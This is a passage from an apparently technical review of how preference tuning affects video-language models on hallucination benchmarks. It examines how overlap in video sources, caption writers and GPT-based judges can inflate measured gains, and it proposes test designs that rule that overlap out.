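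A uniform shift towards answering "no" would explain the direction of every change, but not the differences in size. PLLaVA's accuracy dropped by 34 points on the mixed group, yet it rejected only 6% more of the true claims in VideoHallucer, and its accuracy barely changed on the other two EventHallusion groups. Something about the mixed questions must have made the effect larger.

The unexpected event is often brief, such as a woman losing her grip on a weight, and a caption based on ten frames can easily miss it, as with the omitted dog. A model that has repeatedly lost credit for mentioning uncaptioned details might learn to deny that such events happened. No one has tested this possibility.

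The other possibility is a scoring problem. EventHallusion's program checks only the first word of each reply, so a reply that begins by describing the video counts as wrong. The mixed group seems unusually sensitive to the set-up. For VideoChat2, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues report 47.67% on this group and Huang and colleagues report 12.4%, although their figures for the other two groups agree. Counting how many replies began with "yes", "no" or neither would show which explanation is right.

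A clear shift towards "no" can have more than one cause. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of how language models decide whether to act, separated a demand for more evidence from a preference for the word "no" by recoding the questions so that the answers swapped meaning. In 4 of 16 models, the preference for the word accounted for nearly all of the apparent caution. The other 12 remained cautious without it. EventHallusion could apply the same test by asking whether a video was free of accidents, so that "no" meant an accident had happened. A model that only favoured the word "no" would still tend to give that answer, even though it now meant reporting an accident.

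### RRPO: a gain on one benchmark and none on another

No single captioner wrote RRPO's chosen answers, but its effect on LLaVA-Video still varied between the two main hallucination benchmarks that Sarkar and Etemad used. These are the results for tuning with 16 frames:

| Benchmark and part | Before | After RRPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **VideoHallucer, overall** | **50.0** | **55.7** | **+5.7** |
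| Objects and relations | 66.0 | 65.5 | −0.5 |
| Temporal | 56.5 | 65.5 | +9.0 |
| Semantic detail | 65.5 | 71.0 | +5.5 |
| Extrinsic factual | 13.5 | 23.5 | +10.0 |
| Extrinsic non-factual | 48.5 | 53.0 | +4.5 |
| **VidHalluc, overall** | **76.6** | **76.5** | **−0.1** |
| Yes/no questions | 77.9 | 78.4 | +0.5 |
| Multiple choice | 91.4 | 91.6 | +0.2 |
| Scene changes | 60.6 | 59.5 | −1.1 |

Familiarity with the videos does not explain the improvement on VideoHallucer very well. Both benchmarks draw on ActivityNet, which RRPO also uses, but only VideoHallucer improved. Its largest gain was in the factual category, which uses instructional videos that are not among RRPO's listed sources. The objects and relations category, which shares VidOR videos with RRPO, did not improve.

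The tuning may have improved something that VideoHallucer tests and VidHalluc doesn't. LLaVA-Video was already near the top of VidHalluc's multiple-choice section, so it had little left to gain there. That can't explain the results on the yes/no questions or the scene changes, where it had plenty of room to improve. VidHalluc can also register an effect of RRPO, since VideoChat2 rose from 73.3 to 76.4 and LongVU from 67.3 to 71.7.

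Alternatively, RRPO may have changed how LLaVA-Video answers yes/no questions, which were part of its training data. Being less ready to say "yes" could help the model in VideoHallucer's factual category, where the false claim is often a sensible next step in a recipe. The same change would do little on VidHalluc's paired yes/no questions about actions, where a general bias towards "yes" or "no" helps on one clip and hurts on the other.

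LLaVA-Video had no strong lean toward "yes" or "no" to correct, though. *Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025) found a yes percentage difference of only 1.4 for the 7-billion-parameter version, compared with 37.3 for Video-ChatGPT. An even balance overall could hide a lean in one category, and a score of 13.5 on the factual questions suggests a problem there. Separate scores for the basic and hallucinated questions would help, but Sarkar and Etemad break their results down only by category.

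Finally, the disagreement may be unrelated to overlap. Gong and colleagues compared five models on several video benchmarks and found that the rankings often conflicted. EVA, a system that searches a video for relevant moments, was the best of the five at questions about long videos and the worst on VideoHallucer. They also warn that a hallucination measure that distinguishes between models on one kind of video can fail to do so on another. A gain on one such benchmark and none on another is therefore weak evidence for any particular cause.

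Training-free methods can't pick up a captioner's style, which makes them a useful comparison. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues raised LLaVA-NeXT-Video's accuracy on EventHallusion's yes/no questions from 64.79% to 67.48% by contrasting its predictions with those it made from fewer frames. Xing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VADER*, directed more of LLaVA-Video's attention to the footage and lowered the scores of words that the model still rated as likely when the most informative parts of each frame were hidden. With these changes, the model scored 72.60% on EventHallusion, higher than the RRPO version. So scores on this benchmark can improve without a preference set, but such methods can still change how readily a model answers "yes".

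### Measuring style overlap

The most basic check is to score replies of equal length. Suppose that short replies pass 50% of the time and long ones 70%, both before and after tuning. If the share of long replies rises from 20% to 70%, accuracy goes from 54% to 64%, although replies of a given length are no better than they were. Researchers can sort replies into length bands and compute

$$G_{\text{matched}} = \sum_b w_b\,(a_{1,b}-a_{0,b}),$$

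where $a_{0,b}$ and $a_{1,b}$ are the accuracies in band $b$ before and after tuning and $w_b$ is a fixed weight for that band. In this example the matched gain is 0, not 10.

The weakness of this method is that the model determines the length of its replies, and may write more when a question is easy. Giving both versions the same word limit avoids this if both stay within it. Longer replies can also be better, so a gain that disappears after matching may still be real, but it means the model improved by writing more.

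Counting omissions separately from false statements would also reveal when a model had only learned to say less. *ARGUS* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2025) does this by comparing free-form descriptions with human-written captions. The tuned model in the dog example should then score worse on omissions if the human-written caption mentions the dog.

Text-distance measures can test whether tuning moved a model's replies towards one captioner's writing. They might compare word frequencies, or embeddings of whole sentences. Simply measuring the distance to the test's reference answers isn't enough, because a more accurate reply should come closer to any accurate reference. It is better to use two references for each video, $r_A$ from the captioner behind the training text and $r_B$ from an independent writer. With $y_0$ and $y_1$ as the replies before and after tuning and $d$ as the distance,

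$$\Delta = \left[d(y_0,r_A)-d(y_1,r_A)\right]-\left[d(y_0,r_B)-d(y_1,r_B)\right].$$

A $\Delta$ near zero means the replies moved about equally towards both references. A clearly positive value means they moved further towards the training captioner. Researchers could then check whether the test questions with the largest $\Delta$ also account for most of the gain.

For yes/no tests, the form of the question matters more than the wording of a reference answer. *Exploring Hallucination of Large Multimodal Models in Video Understanding* (2025) measures how often a model answers inconsistently across two versions of the same question, one with "yes" as the correct answer and one with "no". Repeating this measurement before and after tuning would show whether a gain depended on one form of the question.

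The most direct check is to have another captioner write new reference answers and then rescore the model's saved replies with the same judge. If LLaVA-Hound's 9.7-point gain on the four other datasets fell to 6 points, the 3.7-point difference would be an estimate of how much of the gain depended on GPT-4V's text.

If the new captioner only rewrites GPT-4V's answers, the phrasing and length change, but a dog that GPT-4V left out will still be missing. A caption written from the video itself may include the dog. Using both methods would separate the effect of wording from the effect of omissions. The new captioner might have learned from GPT-4V's captions and miss the same things, so people would need to check a sample of the new references against the videos.

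## When the same judge labels the training pairs and scores the test

If ChatGPT picked the chosen replies in training and also scores the test, tuning can teach a model to write the kinds of wrong answers that ChatGPT tends to mark as correct. The score could then rise even on new videos with captions from another model, because replacing a benchmark's reference answers doesn't change which model grades the replies.

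### How a judge's errors enter the gain

Suppose careful viewers watched every test video and marked every reply. Let $a_0$ be the share of replies they would mark correct before tuning, and $a_1$ the share after. A judge will pass some replies that the viewers would fail, and fail some that they would pass. Let $e_0$ be its average error before tuning, meaning the share of all replies that it wrongly passes minus the share that it wrongly fails, and let $e_1$ be the same figure after tuning. The judge's scores are $a_0+e_0$ and $a_1+e_1$, so the measured gain is

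$$G = (a_1-a_0) + (e_1-e_0).$$

The first bracket is the true gain and the second is the change in the judge's average error. The second bracket is zero if the judge overscores by the same amount before and after tuning, but not if the overscoring depends on something that tuning changes.

The table compares two invented judges on a test of 100 questions. Judge A passes 10 wrong replies each time. Judge B passes half of the wrong replies that are long and detailed. If judge B also labelled the training pairs, it probably marked many such replies as chosen, so tuning makes them more common, rising from 10 to 30 in this example.

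| Judge | Correct replies, before → after | Wrong replies passed, before → after | Score, before → after | Measured gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: same number of errors | 50 → 56 | 10 → 10 | 60 → 66 | 6 | 6 |
| B: generous to detailed replies | 50 → 52 | 5 → 15 | 55 → 67 | 12 | 2 |

Judge B applied the same rule before and after tuning. Ten points of the twelve-point gain it measured come from the model writing more replies that this rule scores incorrectly.

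Judging errors unrelated to style usually make a gain look smaller. If a judge passes a share $f$ of wrong replies and fails a share $m$ of correct ones, and tuning changes neither share, the measured gain is $(1-f-m)$ times the true gain. With $f$ at 20% and $m$ at 10%, a true gain of 10 points would measure as 7. An unreliable judge therefore can't explain a large gain unless it is also more lenient towards the tuned model than the untuned one. Training on the judge's labels is one way that could happen.

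### LLaVA-Hound's judge

Zhang and colleagues scored their own benchmark with gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, a dated version of ChatGPT, because that version had labelled the preference set. A grade of 3 therefore means the same thing in training and testing, but any bias that distorted the labels can distort the score in the same direction. The gains of 9 to 10 points on that benchmark include any change that tuning caused in the judge's error.

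They had compared this kind of grading with GPT-4V's. They took 200 videos from each of the three training corpora. Each video had one question and two replies, one of which ChatGPT had preferred. GPT-4V graded the same replies from the video frames, without the caption. The service that ran GPT-4V filtered some out, which left 490 videos with grades for both replies.

The two judges' grades had a correlation of 0.47, so a straight-line fit to one judge's grades would account for only about 22% of the variation in the other's. When ties are excluded, the judges agreed on the better reply more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the same rate held for the whole preference set, GPT-4V would reverse up to about 5,000 of the 17,000 pairs.

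GPT-4V also gave higher grades, averaging 3.5 against ChatGPT's 2.9. Over three-quarters of ChatGPT's grades were within 1.31 points of GPT-4V's, but this is a loose standard on a five-point scale, where a failing 2 is within 1.31 points of a passing 3.

Zhang and colleagues say the results cautiously support their benchmark. The results do show that grades based on captions are related to grades based on frames. However, GPT-4V also wrote the captions, so the two judges could agree because of a shared mistake. For instance, if GPT-4V misread the "Jimmy's BBQ" shirt again while grading, it would agree with ChatGPT that "Johnny's BBQ" was correct.

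The disagreements are just as hard to interpret. ChatGPT may have missed something that the caption left out, or GPT-4V may have misread the frames, and the published figures don't separate these cases. To tell them apart, people would have to score the same replies against the videos. The sample also consisted of pairs in which ChatGPT had already scored one reply above the other, and agreement might be lower on replies closer in quality.

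The biggest limitation of the comparison for assessing the gain is that all the replies came from the model before DPO. The comparison therefore provides evidence about $e_0$ but not $e_1$, and the effect of judge overlap would appear in the difference between them.

### Changing the version of ChatGPT

Zhang and colleagues also scored the older tests, which have one-word reference answers, with three versions of GPT-3.5. The gains from DPO, in percentage points, were:

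| Version | MSVD-QA | MSR-VTT-QA | TGIF-QA | Average score, before → after | Average gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0301 (labelled the pairs) | 2.9 | 8.3 | 10.5 | 74.83 → 82.03 | 7.2 | 29% |
| 0613 | 5.0 | 11.4 | 7.9 | 62.65 → 70.75 | 8.1 | 22% |
| 1106 | 5.0 | 12.6 | 12.0 | 67.76 → 77.61 | 9.9 | 31% |

If tuning had taught the model the peculiarities of version 0301, the gain should have been largest under that version. Instead it was the smallest, partly because 0301 gave higher scores to begin with and left less room for improvement. Measured by the share of errors removed, the gain under 0301 falls between those under the other two versions, so there is still no sign of a special advantage under the version that labelled the pairs.

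The comparison can't rule out a preference that all three versions share, since they belong to one family and OpenAI may have trained them on much of the same material. A judge's preferences in phrasing or detail also have less room to affect the score when reference answers are one word long than when they are full sentences, as in LLaVA-Hound's own benchmark. Zhang and colleagues scored that benchmark with version 0301 only, so the tests with the most overlap lack such a comparison.

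The judge's version matters a lot when comparing scores between papers. Video-LLaVA averaged 71.0% under version 0301 and 59.7% under 0613, a drop larger than any of the three average gains. However, the seven models that Zhang and colleagues tested ranked in the same order under all three versions.

### Tests that need no judge

VideoHallucer and the yes/no questions in EventHallusion avoid this problem because a program compares each yes or no with the reference answer. *Enhancing Video Representations with Spatiotemporal-Semantic Residual to Mitigate Hallucinations* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports using no language model to score either. VidHalluc's yes/no and multiple-choice questions also have fixed answers that a program can check.

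A lenient judge therefore can't have produced the VideoHallucer gains of RRPO (50.0 to 55.7 for LLaVA-Video) or VistaDPO (17.8 to 54.3 for Video-LLaVA). A judge's labels can still change how a model answers such questions, for example by making it more likely to answer "no", but an answer counts as correct only when it matches the reference.

Scoring programs also make errors, and these don't necessarily cancel out when comparing a model before and after tuning. If tuning makes a model begin more replies with a description, EventHallusion's first-word check will mark more correct answers wrong, and the measured gain will be too small.

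EventHallusion's descriptions and several general tests do need a judge, and the choice still differed between papers in 2026:

| Test | Judge | Source |
|---|---|---|
| EventHallusion, descriptions | gpt-5.6-luna | Cai and colleagues |
| ActivityNet-QA | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Gao and colleagues |
| VideoHallu (questions about AI-generated videos) | GPT-4o-mini | Gao and colleagues |
| MMVU (expert-level questions), except multiple choice without written reasoning | GPT-4o | Gao and colleagues |

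All four judges are OpenAI models. OpenAI models also helped make three training sets: ChatGPT labelled LLaVA-Hound's pairs, GPT-4 wrote the replies in VistaDPO-7k, and GPT-4o-mini checked and rewrote replies for RRPO. If a model is tuned on any of these sets and tested on EventHallusion's descriptions, the judge probably at least belongs to the same family as the model that helped make the training data, even though the two model names differ.

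Different judges also make scores harder to compare. Cai and colleagues report a combined EventHallusion score of 23.35% for untuned Video-LLaVA, or 166 of 711 items. The benchmark's developers, who used GPT-4o to judge the descriptions, reported results that combine to about 30%. Something in the set-up besides the newer judge must also have changed, because even if all 166 correct items were yes/no answers, Video-LLaVA would have got only 40.6% of those questions right, compared with 45.97% in the original results.

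Gao and colleagues' results may include a case of family overlap outside preference tuning. They left Video-LLaVA unchanged and trained a small added network on 3,000 items from ShareGPT4Video, whose captions came from GPT-4V and GPT-4. They then repeated the training with two other datasets.

| Training data | VideoHallu, scored by GPT-4o-mini | VideoHallucer, scored by a program |
|---|---|---|
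| None | 40.33 | 16.80 |
| ShareGPT4Video | 49.70 | 28.28 |
| LLaVA-Video-178k | 47.93 | 28.59 |
| TA-AE dataset | 47.41 | 27.77 |

ShareGPT4Video gave the best result on the test with a GPT judge but not on the test without one, as family overlap would predict. But the advantage is only about two points, and AI models also generated the text in LLaVA-Video-178k. All three datasets raised both scores by at least seven points.

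### How reliable are judges that can see the video?

The simplest alternative to grading from captions is to show the judge the video. *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (Chen, Mahmood and Dras, 2026) tests how well this works with a benchmark called VidHalLoc (distinct from VidHalluc). It has 2,000 pairs of answers about 1,090 videos, each pairing a correct answer with a wrong one that differs in a single detail. In one pair, a group of people is riding horses through shallow ocean water in the correct answer and leading them in the wrong one.

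The evaluator receives one answer at a time, with no indication that another exists, and must accept or reject it. It succeeds on a pair only if it accepts the correct answer and rejects the wrong one. Random guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs. Chen and colleagues ran fifteen evaluators on 800 of the pairs. Four were detectors designed specifically to check whether text matches a video or image, and the rest were general video-language models and agents built on such models.

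The last column of the table shows the gain each evaluator would report if a model's true accuracy rose by 10 points, calculated with the formula for constant error rates.

| Evaluator | Accepts correct answers (%) | Rejects wrong answers (%) | Both (%) | Measured gain for a true gain of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 98.25 | 84.63 | 83.63 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 95.50 | 84.50 | 81.00 | 8.0 |
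| GPT-5 | 83.63 | 92.75 | 79.50 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.13 | 48.00 | 46.75 | 4.6 |
| FIFA (dedicated detector) | 44.25 | 88.88 | 34.63 | 3.3 |
| Owl-Con (dedicated detector) | 67.50 | 59.25 | 33.13 | 2.7 |
| PAC-S (dedicated detector) | 47.75 | 56.88 | 7.25 | 0.5 |
| EMScore (dedicated detector) | 66.63 | 37.13 | 6.50 | 0.4 |

Replacing the judge that labelled the training pairs with any of the four dedicated detectors in this test would hide most of a real improvement. PAC-S and EMScore did worse than guessing on pairs because they usually gave both answers the same verdict. They measure how similar the text and footage are overall, which barely changes when one detail does.

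The best general models were much more reliable, though they made more errors on some kinds of question than on others. On average, the fifteen evaluators succeeded on 54.5% of pairs about objects, numbers, attributes and positions, and 35.0% of pairs about actions, the order of events and camera movement. Chen and colleagues' figures imply that Gemini-3-Flash accepted 5% of wrong answers in the first group and 33% in the second. It accepted both answers about the horses, as did most of the others.

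Uneven errors like these can change $e$ even if the judge had no part in training. Suppose 40 of a model's 100 replies are wrong. If all 40 mistakes are about objects, Gemini-3-Flash would wrongly pass about 2 of them. If tuning replaced them with 40 mistakes about actions, the judge would wrongly pass about 13. The score would rise by 11 points with no change in true accuracy. A complete shift is unlikely, but tuning that mainly corrects object errors would push the score in the same direction.

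These error rates may not carry over to ordinary benchmarks. AI agents wrote the answers in VidHalLoc, and each wrong answer has exactly one altered detail, whereas a real reply can have several errors or only more obvious ones. The results also don't apply to judges that see only text, such as those used for LLaVA-Hound and for EventHallusion's descriptions. None of the answers came from a tuned model, so the test can't show whether a judge is more lenient toward a model trained on its labels.

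### Related judges in text-only studies

The most direct evidence on that point comes from text-only language models. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied whether a judge favours models trained on data from the judge itself or a related model, the effect named in the title. GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-flash and LLaMA-3.3-70B each wrote answers to 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of a smaller model, the student, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another.

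Let $W(i,j)$ be the share of comparisons that student $i$ wins when model $j$ is the judge. The leakage score first measures how far a student's result with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average under the two judges:

$$L_i = \frac{W(i,i)-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i}, \qquad \bar W_i=\frac{W(i,i)+W(i,j)}{2}.$$

The score for a pair is the average of $L_i$ and $L_j$. If two students were equally good and each won 60% of the comparisons judged by its own teacher and 40% of those judged by the other's, the score would be 20%.

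For Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. In the same symmetrical case, each judge would have given its own student about 62% of the wins. The score was 16.4% for LLaMA and Gemini, but −0.1% for GPT-4o and LLaMA. Results with a larger student were similar. A shared model doesn't always produce leakage, and in these tests leakage was large only when Gemini was one of the two judges.

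Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between teacher and judge, and the training method, for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair:

| Text-only condition | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model writes the answers and judges | 23.6% |
| Judge from the same series (such as GPT-4-turbo for GPT-4o) | 8.9% |
| Judge from the same family but another series (such as GPT-3.5-turbo) | 2.8% |
| Same model labels pairs for DPO and judges | 5.2% |

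The DPO condition is the closest to LLaVA-Hound. Li and colleagues first trained the students on human-written answers. They then sampled two replies to each prompt, had GPT-4o or Gemini choose between them, and trained the students on those choices. The score of 5.2% corresponds to a split of about 53 to 47, so the judge favoured the model trained on its labels, but far less than it favoured a model trained on text it had written.

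If video models behave similarly, most of the leakage should come from the training before DPO, which the gain from DPO doesn't measure. LLaVA-Hound's results are consistent with this. Before DPO, its lead over Video-LLaVA was much larger on the new tests, which use GPT-4V's captions, than on the older ones, while DPO added a similar amount on both. But a leakage score compares two models, and no formula converts it into points of accuracy on a video test.

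Zhang and colleagues also trained versions of LLaVA-Hound on increasing numbers of GPT-4V's video captions, then had GPT-4V grade the captions each version wrote. They treated GPT-4V's grade for its own captions as the upper limit. Scores rose with more training data, but this is weak evidence that the captions became more accurate, because the setup resembles the text-only condition with the most leakage. This problem doesn't affect the reported gain from DPO.

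Writing style seems to account for part of the leakage. When another model rewrote the students' replies to remove their style but keep their meaning, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The starting figure is lower here because a newer Gemini was the judge. Judges did no better than chance at identifying their own students' replies, so the bias apparently doesn't depend on recognising them.

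Li and colleagues also compared GPT-4's choices with people's. GPT-4 was 17.8 percentage points more likely to wrongly choose a related student's reply than to wrongly reject it. Changing the prompt didn't help, but adjusting the judge's output with a separate set of examples cut the difference to 7.3 points. The students included Vicuna, which is also the language model inside LLaVA-Hound. A GPT judge could therefore favour LLaVA-Hound both before and after DPO, and that part of the bias would cancel out in a before-and-after comparison if DPO left Vicuna's writing style unchanged.

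Another text-only experiment changed the model that labels the pairs and kept the test judge fixed. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) tuned two models in three rounds with a method similar to DPO. GPT-4o rated the replies in training and also judged the test, which measured how often a model's answers beat GPT-4o's own, adjusted for length. Llama 3.1 8B's win rate rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, and Mistral 7B's rose from 6.8% to 18.4%.

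When a larger Llama or Mistral model rated the replies instead, the students kept 62% and 82% of those gains. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on using the same model in both roles. The remaining 38% and 18% could come from GPT-4o favoring replies that fit its own labels, or GPT-4o may have been a better rater. GPT-4o also wrote a model answer for each prompt in its runs, so changing the rater probably changed more than the ratings. Each result comes from a single run.

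Evidence is mixed on whether judges favour models from their own family. In *Play Favorites*, a text-only study from 2025, GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models in their families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *CAREBench* (2026), a text-only benchmark of risks to children, found no strong pattern of favouritism when each judge graded alone. A judge can also score its family's replies higher because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tries to separate quality from familiarity by recording the probability the judge assigns to each reply.

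*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tests judges that accept images as well as text. Every judge favoured its own replies to some extent, though GPT-4o did so relatively little. When one Qwen model judged another's replies, it favoured them in nine of the twelve pairings. The study concerns replies that the judge or a related model wrote, whereas in LLaVA-Hound the judge only chose between replies that another model had written.

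## Test designs that would rule overlap out

Researchers can separate the three kinds of overlap by varying each one independently. The test videos can share sources with the training data or come only from other sources. The reference answers can come from the captioner that described the training videos or from people. The scores can come from the judge that labelled the preference set, or from people or a fixed rule. These choices give eight test conditions (2×2×2).

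### The eight conditions

If the effects of overlap simply add up, the gain in any condition is

$$G = r + fS + kC + hJ.$$

Suppose the measured gain is $r + fS + kC + hJ$, where $S$, $C$ and $J$ are each 1 if the video sources, the captioner and the judge, respectively, overlap, and 0 if they don't. The gain without any overlap is $r$, and familiar videos add $f$ points, a shared captioner $k$ and a shared judge $h$. With made-up values of 3 for $r$, 1 for $f$, 2 for $k$ and 4 for $h$, the gain would be 10 points with all three kinds of overlap and 3 with none. Two conditions that differ only in the judge would have gains 4 points apart, which identifies $h$. Similarly, changing only the videos identifies $f$, and changing only the references identifies $k$.

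The effects may not simply add together. A captioner that leaves out sleeping dogs can affect the score only if the scorer relies on its captions. The effect might be 4 points with a judge that reads the caption and 0 with people who watch the video, and the average of 2 would describe neither case. Researchers should therefore report all eight gains, not just an average for each kind of overlap. To isolate the judge's effect, human scorers should grade against the same reference text as the judge, without watching the video.

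The grid takes less work than eight separate tests. Researchers can save each model's replies and rescore them with other references or another scorer, which keeps everything else the same. Comparing overlapping with disjoint videos is harder, because the two sets may differ in difficulty. One solution is to divide the videos into groups A and B, tune one copy of the model on each group, and then ask both copies new questions about all the videos. Suppose copy A scores 64% on group A and copy B scores 60%, while on group B copy A scores 58% and copy B scores 62%. Each copy beats the other by 4 points on the videos it was tuned on. A difference in difficulty between the groups can't explain this, because each comparison uses a single group.

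The table shows where published tests fall in the grid. "Different" means only that the test videos come from corpora with different names or from the open internet.

| Videos | References | Scorer | Published test | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared corpus | Training captioner | Training judge | LLaVA-Hound's own tests on its training corpora | 9.4 |
| Shared corpus | Training captioner | People or a rule | CounterVid's held-out questions with fixed answers | 12 to 25 |
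| Shared corpus | People | Training judge | ActivityNet-QA, after LLaVA-Hound's DPO | −4.4 and −1.6 |
| Shared corpus | People | People or a rule | VideoHallucer, after RRPO (LLaVA-Video) | 5.7 |
| Different | Training captioner | Training judge | LLaVA-Hound's own tests on four other datasets | 9.7 |
| Different | Training captioner | People or a rule | None | – |
| Different | People | Training judge | Older tests with one-word answers, after LLaVA-Hound's DPO | 7.2 |
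| Different | People | People or a rule | EventHallusion yes/no questions, after VistaDPO (Video-LLaVA) | 21.3 |

Some placements are approximate. The older one-word answers are in a "People" row because GPT-4V didn't write them. The judge for ActivityNet-QA was probably a version of GPT-3.5, though not necessarily the one that labelled the pairs. Subtracting one row from another would not isolate an effect, because the rows differ in model, training method and type of question.

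One of the four "Different" rows has no published test. The other three are also empty under a strict definition, because none of their tests includes a check of the footage against every stage of training.

LLaVA-Hound's DPO has results in six of the eight conditions, if VideoHallucer and EventHallusion are included. It has none for the two in which people grade replies against GPT-4V's text. If people graded replies from before and after DPO on the existing tests, their grades would fill both gaps without new training and show how much of the 9-to-10-point gains depends on ChatGPT as the judge.

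Which row a test belongs in depends on the training data. *MoHallBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models report human movements that don't occur, using 11,306 clips from five older public datasets, including Charades and HACS. It is a test on different corpora for LLaVA-Hound but on a shared corpus for PaMi-VDPO, because both of PaMi-VDPO's data sources include Charades.

Scoring with a fixed rule removes the need for a judge, but a model can still score better by saying "no" more often. MoHallBench addresses this by asking two questions about each action, whether the video shows it and whether the video shows no one doing it. A model that always says "no" gets exactly one of the two right, so it scores zero on the strictest measure, which requires both.

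### Building a source-disjoint test set

The first step is to trace every clip to its original upload and group the clips by upload before dividing them into training and test sets. If an upload supplies six clips and a script independently assigns each one to training with a probability of 80%, all six end up in the same set only about 26% of the time, so the upload usually contributes to both. Re-uploads and near-duplicates belong in the same group as the original. If clip A matches clip B and B matches C, all three should stay together, even if A and C look different.

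*CounterVid*, which makes its training videos with a video generator, keeps all clips that start from the same frame on the same side of the split. Two starting frames could still come from the same upload, so splitting by original upload is safer.

To rule out familiarity with a corpus, researchers have to hold out the whole corpus, not just the shared uploads. This can remove much of the training data. Zhong and colleagues report keeping 6,430 videos from LLaVA-Video-178K, including 2,886 from NExT-QA, 1,325 from ActivityNet and 315 from YouCook2. VideoHallucer also uses these three corpora, so holding them out would remove 70% of the training videos. It would usually be more practical to take the test videos from a corpus that is not in the training data.

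An overlap check has to cover the data used to train the visual encoder, the data from the captioning and instruction stages, and the preference set. A benchmark can also contain clips from another dataset under that dataset's names. MVBench, one of the six benchmarks Zhong and colleagues used, contains Charades clips, so they compared Charades clip identifiers. A search for YouTube codes alone would have missed these clips.

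Developers can also fit a model to a test by using its scores to choose settings. CounterVid's developers found that lowering $\beta$ from 0.7 to 0.5 raised one model's score on their own benchmark from 66.2% to 68.0%. They kept 0.7 because they had tried the variants only on that benchmark. A separate set of development videos, also grouped by upload, would let researchers choose settings without using the test.

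The last step is to add footage recorded after the developers collected the training data for every component, including the encoder. An upload date is not enough, since someone can post an old video today. If the developers of the starting model don't say when they collected its data, the safe choice is footage recorded after they released the model's weights.

### Three ways to find unfamiliar video

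Researchers can use existing footage that datasets rarely include, generate new videos, or film their own. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took the footage for *VERHallu* from 14 episodes of the comedy series *Mr. Bean* and two Mr. Bean films. They avoided existing datasets because those can resemble the data used for instruction tuning, and they considered generated videos too unrealistic. The comedy also makes guessing harder, since Mr. Bean often does things the situation doesn't suggest.

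VERHallu has 574 clips, most of them one or two minutes long, and 7,676 questions about causes, the order of events and which events form part of others. Annotators wrote the correct answers and several wrong ones, including two that would be plausible to someone who had read only the question and two that would be plausible to someone who had also seen the setting. A program can score the replies because the model only picks a number.

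Of the 7,676 questions, 967 use a clip in which the event never happens, so the correct answer is that the video does not contain enough information. People answered 96.8% of these correctly, while LLaVA-NeXT answered 2.7% correctly. These questions are a useful check for models that answer from the question alone.

The main weakness is that models may already have seen rarely used footage. *Mr. Bean* is well known, copies of its scenes circulate online, and a language model may have been trained on plot summaries. The developers do not report testing the models for prior knowledge of the episodes. Researchers could check by giving a model the episode title and the question without the video. The footage is also narrow because one character appears throughout, so a gain here might not carry over to sports or cooking videos.

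VERHallu may also be too hard to show gains in weaker models. It tests LLaVA-NeXT with and without DPO but does not name the preference set. Accuracy on the ordinary multiple-choice questions, weighted by the number of questions, was 14.2% without DPO and 17.4% with it. Guessing among seven options would give 14.3%. On questions that require classifying how two events are related, both versions scored about 18%, below the 33% expected from guessing. "None" was the right answer to 63% of those questions, and the models probably chose it too rarely.

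Generated videos avoid the problem of old copies because no one could have uploaded them before they were generated. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide*, built 1,000 pairs this way with a method called PairFlow. GPT-4.1 wrote short stories with a blank for one detail, such as whether a woman chooses or folds a dress. An image generator drew the opening frame, and an image editor changed that detail for the second version. The video generators Wan2.1 and Wan2.2 then produced each 15-second video as three five-second clips, with each later clip starting from the last frame of the one before.

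The two videos in a pair have almost the same background, so a model can't rely on the setting to answer questions about the action. Pairs with an unchanged scene have an average similarity of 0.94, compared with 0.21 for random pairs. Some pairs instead show the same video forwards and backwards, to test the order of events.

People checked the stories, clips, pairs and questions. They accepted about 63% of the older generator's clips on the first attempt and 83% of the newer one's. The resulting benchmark, VidPair-Halluc, has 11,523 questions. GPT-4o judges the open-ended answers, so only the yes/no and multiple-choice parts belong in the rule-based half of the grid.

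Generated videos can contain unnatural movement, and reversed clips can show physically impossible events, so a gain may not carry over to ordinary footage. Some questions may also be unclear. People scored only 74.3% on the yes/no part, which requires consistent answers across a pair. The best model that Huang and colleagues tested, Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored 49.2%.

New recordings give the most certainty that a model has not seen the test. Researchers could film a person repairing a bicycle in one clip and only cleaning it in another, wearing the same clothes in the same yard. They would know what happened in each clip without relying on a captioner, and could keep the files private until the evaluation.

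A test set of new recordings is limited in scale because a small group can film only so many people, places and activities. Staged actions may also look simpler or slower than real ones. Once the group publishes the recordings, later models may train on them. Sending them to a commercial model for testing carries a similar risk if the provider keeps the data. A sensible compromise is to use a small private set of recordings to check the result from a larger public test.

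### Tuning and testing on generated videos

CounterVid also uses generated videos for training. It takes one frame from a real clip and has Claude, Anthropic's language model, suggest several actions that could follow. An image editor makes a final frame for each action, and Wan2.2 generates about three seconds of video between the two frames. For instance, a frame with a bowl of popcorn might lead to a clip of someone tipping the bowl and spilling the popcorn.

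Every video in the preference set is generated, with only its starting frame taken from a real clip. Of the 26,167 pairs, about 70% compare two videos for the same answer, and 30% compare two answers for the same video. Some questions are about a single action, and others are about the order of several clips joined together.

The table gives accuracy before and after tuning on CounterVid's own held-out questions and on four outside benchmarks.

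| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterVid, held-out questions | 36.9 → 45.2 | 57.8 → 66.2 | 53.8 → 74.0 |
| EventHallusion | 59.4 → 64.4 | 70.1 → 72.5 | 64.6 → 73.7 |
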